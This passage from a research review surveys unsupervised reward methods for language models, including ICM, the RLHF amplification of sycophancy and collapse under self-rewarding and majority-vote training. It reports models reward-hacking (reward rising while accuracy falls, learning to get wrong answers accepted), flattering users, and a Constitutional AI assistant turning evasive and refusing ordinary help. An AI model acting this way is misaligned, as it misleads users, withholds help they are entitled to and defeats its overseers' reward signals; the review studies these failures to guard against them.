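Moving to the stronger model added 10 or 11 points, while ten times as much data added 5 or 6. This fits the idea that ICM mostly brings out what a model has already learned.

The ICM reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons beat those trained on 512 human labels, by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet. Against models trained on 5,000 human labels, ICM was still slightly ahead with Haiku but behind on average with Sonnet. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, Chat-hard and Math-debiased, most of the reward models did little better than chance. The Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66.

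Sonnet evidently learned something from human labels that ICM did not bring out. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to outperform human labels once models are far better than people at the task. That is plausible for mathematics, but it is less clear what it would mean for a model to be far better than people at judging how blunt an answer should be.

The human-supervised Sonnet reward model was more accurate on average on RewardBench, yet the assistants scored about the same. A reward model's benchmark accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to how well an assistant trained with it will perform.

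### How training enlarges a small error

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how this happens, using the formula that Christian and colleagues used to compare Llama and Gemma. At its optimum, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller β means stronger training, so 1/β measures its strength.

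Suppose an assistant flatters the user in 10% of its answers to a certain kind of request and is honest in the other 90%. The reward model scores the flattering answers just 0.2 higher, the gap it would learn from labels that favoured them 55% of the time.

| Strength of training (1/β) | Factor applied to the odds of flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 23% |
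| 10 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 20 | 54.6 | 86% |

A 55% preference for flattering responses would be hard to notice in the labels, especially if few comparisons involved flattery. Yet with the strongest training in the table, that preference produces an assistant that flatters most of the time.

The result also depends on how often the assistant flattered before training. If it had flattered in only 0.1% of its answers, the same reward and the strongest training would have raised the share to about 5%. Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to the initial share of flattering answers times the share of honest ones, so there is little flattery to amplify in a model that almost never flatters.

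A reward can favour honesty on average and still increase flattery. Suppose every honest answer scores 0, while nine in ten flattering answers score −0.3 and the tenth scores 1. The flattering answers average −0.17, below the honest answers' 0. At a strength of 1, flattery falls from 10% to about 9%, but at a strength of 3 it rises to about 21%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few high-scoring flattering answers. Testing a reward model on typical answers could miss this.

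In the forum discussion of ICM, one reader worried that an overconfident reward model would make such problems worse. Another replied that the problem is usually a reward that ranks bad answers above good ones, and that multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change the ranking. By the formula, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a developer could offset it by doubling β, but changing β can't correct a wrong ranking.

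Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreeing with the user, and derive the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising above its level before training. The developer would have to know about the problem already, as with inherited leanings, and be able to measure agreement.

### Rewards from a model's own confidence

The next-token reward that Li and colleagues derived scores an answer by how likely the model is to write it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for self-rewarding training. It uses the same kind of reward and recalculates it from the updated model in each round.

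Such training moves a model towards always giving its most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right or good. With β = 1, the formula above squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the earlier example of a 60/40 split between "yes" and "no", the more probable answer rises from 60% to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested five rewards of this general type on mathematics, using a pretrained Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. One of them, majority voting, has the model answer a problem many times and rewards the most common answer. At first, training on this reward matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after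 about 1,000 steps.

The form of the collapse depended on the formula. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the product. This formula ranks answers as the next-token reward does when all tokens count equally. Averaging the log probabilities led to repetitive text, because repeated words are easy to predict. Both habits came from the way the reward combines token probabilities, not from the developer or any human verdict.

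He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases it became more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong. Two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. Training on six problems for which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong still led the model to the right answer on two other problems, because its confidence happened to favor the right answers there.

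Other experiments found similar limits. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that training with a reward based on majority voting stayed stable only when a model specialised in mathematics was trained on mathematics. Even in that case, training with a reward for the model's own certainty collapsed after about 200 steps. In one experiment covered by *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

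The review also gives a reason why majority voting works early on. In one study, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. For example, if the correct answer is 15 and the majority answer is 12, an answer of 9 still correctly gets no reward. When two answers are compared, however, a wrong label always rewards the wrong one.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also defends majority voting, by examining whether its errors across a batch of problems have a shared component. Errors on separate mathematics problems may push the model in different directions and partly cancel out, but errors from a leaning towards flattery are unlikely to, because they push in the same direction every time.

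ICM is less exposed to some of these failures. Its reward model learns from judgments about answers, not from the assistant's confidence in its own answers, and it stays fixed while the assistant trains. The scores of Wen and colleagues' assistant showed no sign of collapse. But a fixed reward isn't a reliable defence. In *Checking the Checkers*, an assistant learned to exploit a frozen measure of certainty after about 100 steps, while a version of the measure that was updated during training lasted 150.

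### Answers that convince the judge

A model can also reward itself by judging finished answers, which is closer to what ICM's reward model does. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made the answers it accepted more likely and those it rejected less likely. The required answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low.

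After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but only about 20% were correct, the same share as before. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy hardly changed. The problem therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not the training algorithm.

Other models also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. A Llama judge accepted 57%, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. Even a panel of three judges, which accepted an answer only when all three agreed, accepted 55%. This is a reason for caution about the Claude 4 Sonnet result, since a separate reward model may give high scores to the same wrong answers as the one used in training.

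The judge could solve 93% of the problems itself. It accepted only about 1% of the wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer first, but still accepted 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. The model could work out the right answers, but its verdicts on finished answers mostly followed how plausible they looked. Those verdicts resemble the human simulator's, although the experiment doesn't show that the model was predicting what a person would say.

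The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it was only about 9 points when the model could reason step by step and got 84% right. In a repetition with a Gemma model, three of five training runs drifted this way, although the runs differed only in their random seeds.

Having the judge write its own answer first works for mathematics because it can then check for an exact match. Zhou suggests that for open-ended requests the judge might commit to a list of criteria instead, but leaves this for future work. If the model wrote the criteria, they would still reflect its own judgment, so developers who want the criteria to express their intentions would have to write them themselves.

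### Principles as a source of intent

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to train assistants partly on a language model's own judgments. A model receives a request, two answers and a written principle, and estimates the probability that each answer is the better one. A reward model is trained on those probabilities and then provides the reward for reinforcement learning. People still judged helpfulness, as they did for Claude 2.

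The developers kept the AI's probabilities for harmlessness between 40% and 60% because this made the assistant's behaviour better and more robust. It probably helped because a 60% preference limits the gap between the two scores to about 0.41, while True/False labels like ICM's set no limit.

Anthropic (2023) asked the public what the principles should be. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them, and the company turned the results into 75 principles. Most statements had broad support, but voters fell into two groups with distinct opinions.

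In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a single principle, "do what's best for humanity", would be enough. Their judge was a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters, which makes the experiment an important predecessor of ICM, although the prompt included a few worked examples. They wrote nine versions of the principle, including one in which the judge had to pick the response that someone who "deeply loves humanity" would prefer. The judge compared answers to 97,706 questions about traits such as a desire for power or self-preservation.

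The resulting reward model recognised several of these traits nearly as well as one trained with a specific principle for each. It also detected ordinary harmful answers better than a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The pretrained model evidently had a concept of harm that a very general phrase could bring out. However, the principle seemed to work for recognising the traits only at the largest model size.

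Kundu and colleagues then trained assistants on the reward. When the reward model used no human labels for helpfulness, the assistant performed best after about 250 training steps and then became evasive. It recommended consulting human experts when asked how to protect something essential for survival. An assistant whose reward model also learned from human helpfulness labels avoided this problem.

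The researchers think the missing helpfulness data caused the evasiveness. The wording may also have contributed. In four of the nine versions, the question is which response carries less threat, risk or harm, and a refusal usually carries very little. Whether the evasiveness counts as a failure depends on the standard. Crowdworkers, who were told to mark down evasive answers, came to rate this assistant lower, but a model trained to predict harmfulness scores rated it the most harmless of the three assistants in the study.

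### What the model adds to a principle

Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach leaves the AI system to interpret "good for humanity". They expect its interpretation to vary by language and era, and presume that the distribution of the pretraining text determines it in some complex way. If so, the values come mainly from that text, but they didn't test this by changing the text. Tice and colleagues' later experiments with altered training text make the idea more plausible but don't show how a model interprets this particular phrase.

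Both assistants trained with the general principle declined to give an opinion when asked about welcoming immigrants, and one explained that people should decide such matters. The principle is short, and none of its nine versions includes an instruction to be politically neutral. The neutrality may have come from the judge's reading of phrases about putting humanity's interests before an AI's own, or from the answers the judge had to compare.

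*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measures this freedom by having five models judge whether responses comply with 56 rules. For a rule about indicating "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models were not unanimous in more than 85% of scenarios. The same was true of a rule about equality and fair treatment. Unanimity is a demanding test, since five judges who each independently gave the more common verdict 68% of the time would split in about 85% of cases. Even so, a reward based on such a rule would depend heavily on which model applied it.

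Longer documents, such as the constitution that Anthropic has Claude use to rank responses, reduce this freedom but don't remove it. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) finds that OpenAI's models disagree where the spec contradicts itself or is ambiguous. In one example, the models gave clearly different answers that all complied with the spec. The spec didn't establish which answer was best, so something else determined each model's choice.

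Wen and colleagues propose having ICM label which answer better follows a principle. This would change how a model resolves what the principle leaves unclear. Kundu and colleagues' judge assessed each comparison separately, so it could apply a principle differently from one case to the next. ICM favours labels that fit together, so if "kind" could mean either sparing someone's feelings or telling them what they need to know, ICM would tend to use one meaning throughout.

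A consistent reading is easier to identify and correct, but any error in it applies everywhere. The reading may also follow a more conspicuous feature than the one the principle names, since no method that Canavan and colleagues tested reliably prevented this. Separate labels for each principle would let the developer decide how much honesty should count against kindness, a decision the model makes when it is asked only which answer is "more helpful, harmless, and honest".

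### Checking the model's reading

One easy check is to ask the model what rule it is following. A reader who was replicating ICM did this every 100 calls and reported the results in a comment on Wen and colleagues' forum post. On TruthfulQA, the model described one group as factually correct or carefully qualified statements and the other as myths and oversimplifications, which is close to the distinction the benchmark is meant to test. On a set of everyday moral dilemmas, it described one group as restraint or self-care and the other as assertive, duty-bound risk-taking.

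In the second description, neither side is obviously the moral one, so a developer who had asked for the more ethical choice might have received labels for boldness. But a model's explanation may not match what it does. A better test would be to give the stated rule to people who haven't seen the labels and check whether they can reproduce the labels.

As another check, *Beyond Preferences* (2026) has a language model pick the response that better follows a principle, or abstain if the principle isn't relevant, and counts how often the model's pick matches a person's preference. A low match rate could mean that the model misread the principle or that the person cared about something else. Asking people which response better follows the principle, rather than which they prefer, would distinguish these explanations.

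Developers can then use the disagreements to rewrite the principle. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes a procedure that gives a model the comparisons a principle gets wrong, along with some it gets right, and prompts it to write a more precise version that fixes the errors and keeps the correct results. This makes the developer's meaning more explicit, as long as the human judgments used for correction reflect that meaning and not just the raters' tastes.

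Cases may convey some of a principle's meaning more easily than definitions do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends supplementing principles with human decisions about particular cases from a wide range of contexts and cultures, much as court decisions clarify a law. For a principle about kindness, a case could pair a flattering answer with an honest answer to the same request, along with a decision about which is kinder and why.

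Experiments in mathematics suggest that a small number of human decisions could have a large effect. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations eventually learned to get wrong answers accepted, but including correct answers for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. The choice of examples can matter too. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they chose them at random. In a set of 5,000 comparisons, 1% would be 50 human decisions, few enough for a developer to discuss each one carefully. These studies did not test whether that would be enough for a principle such as kindness, where the people making the decisions may disagree.
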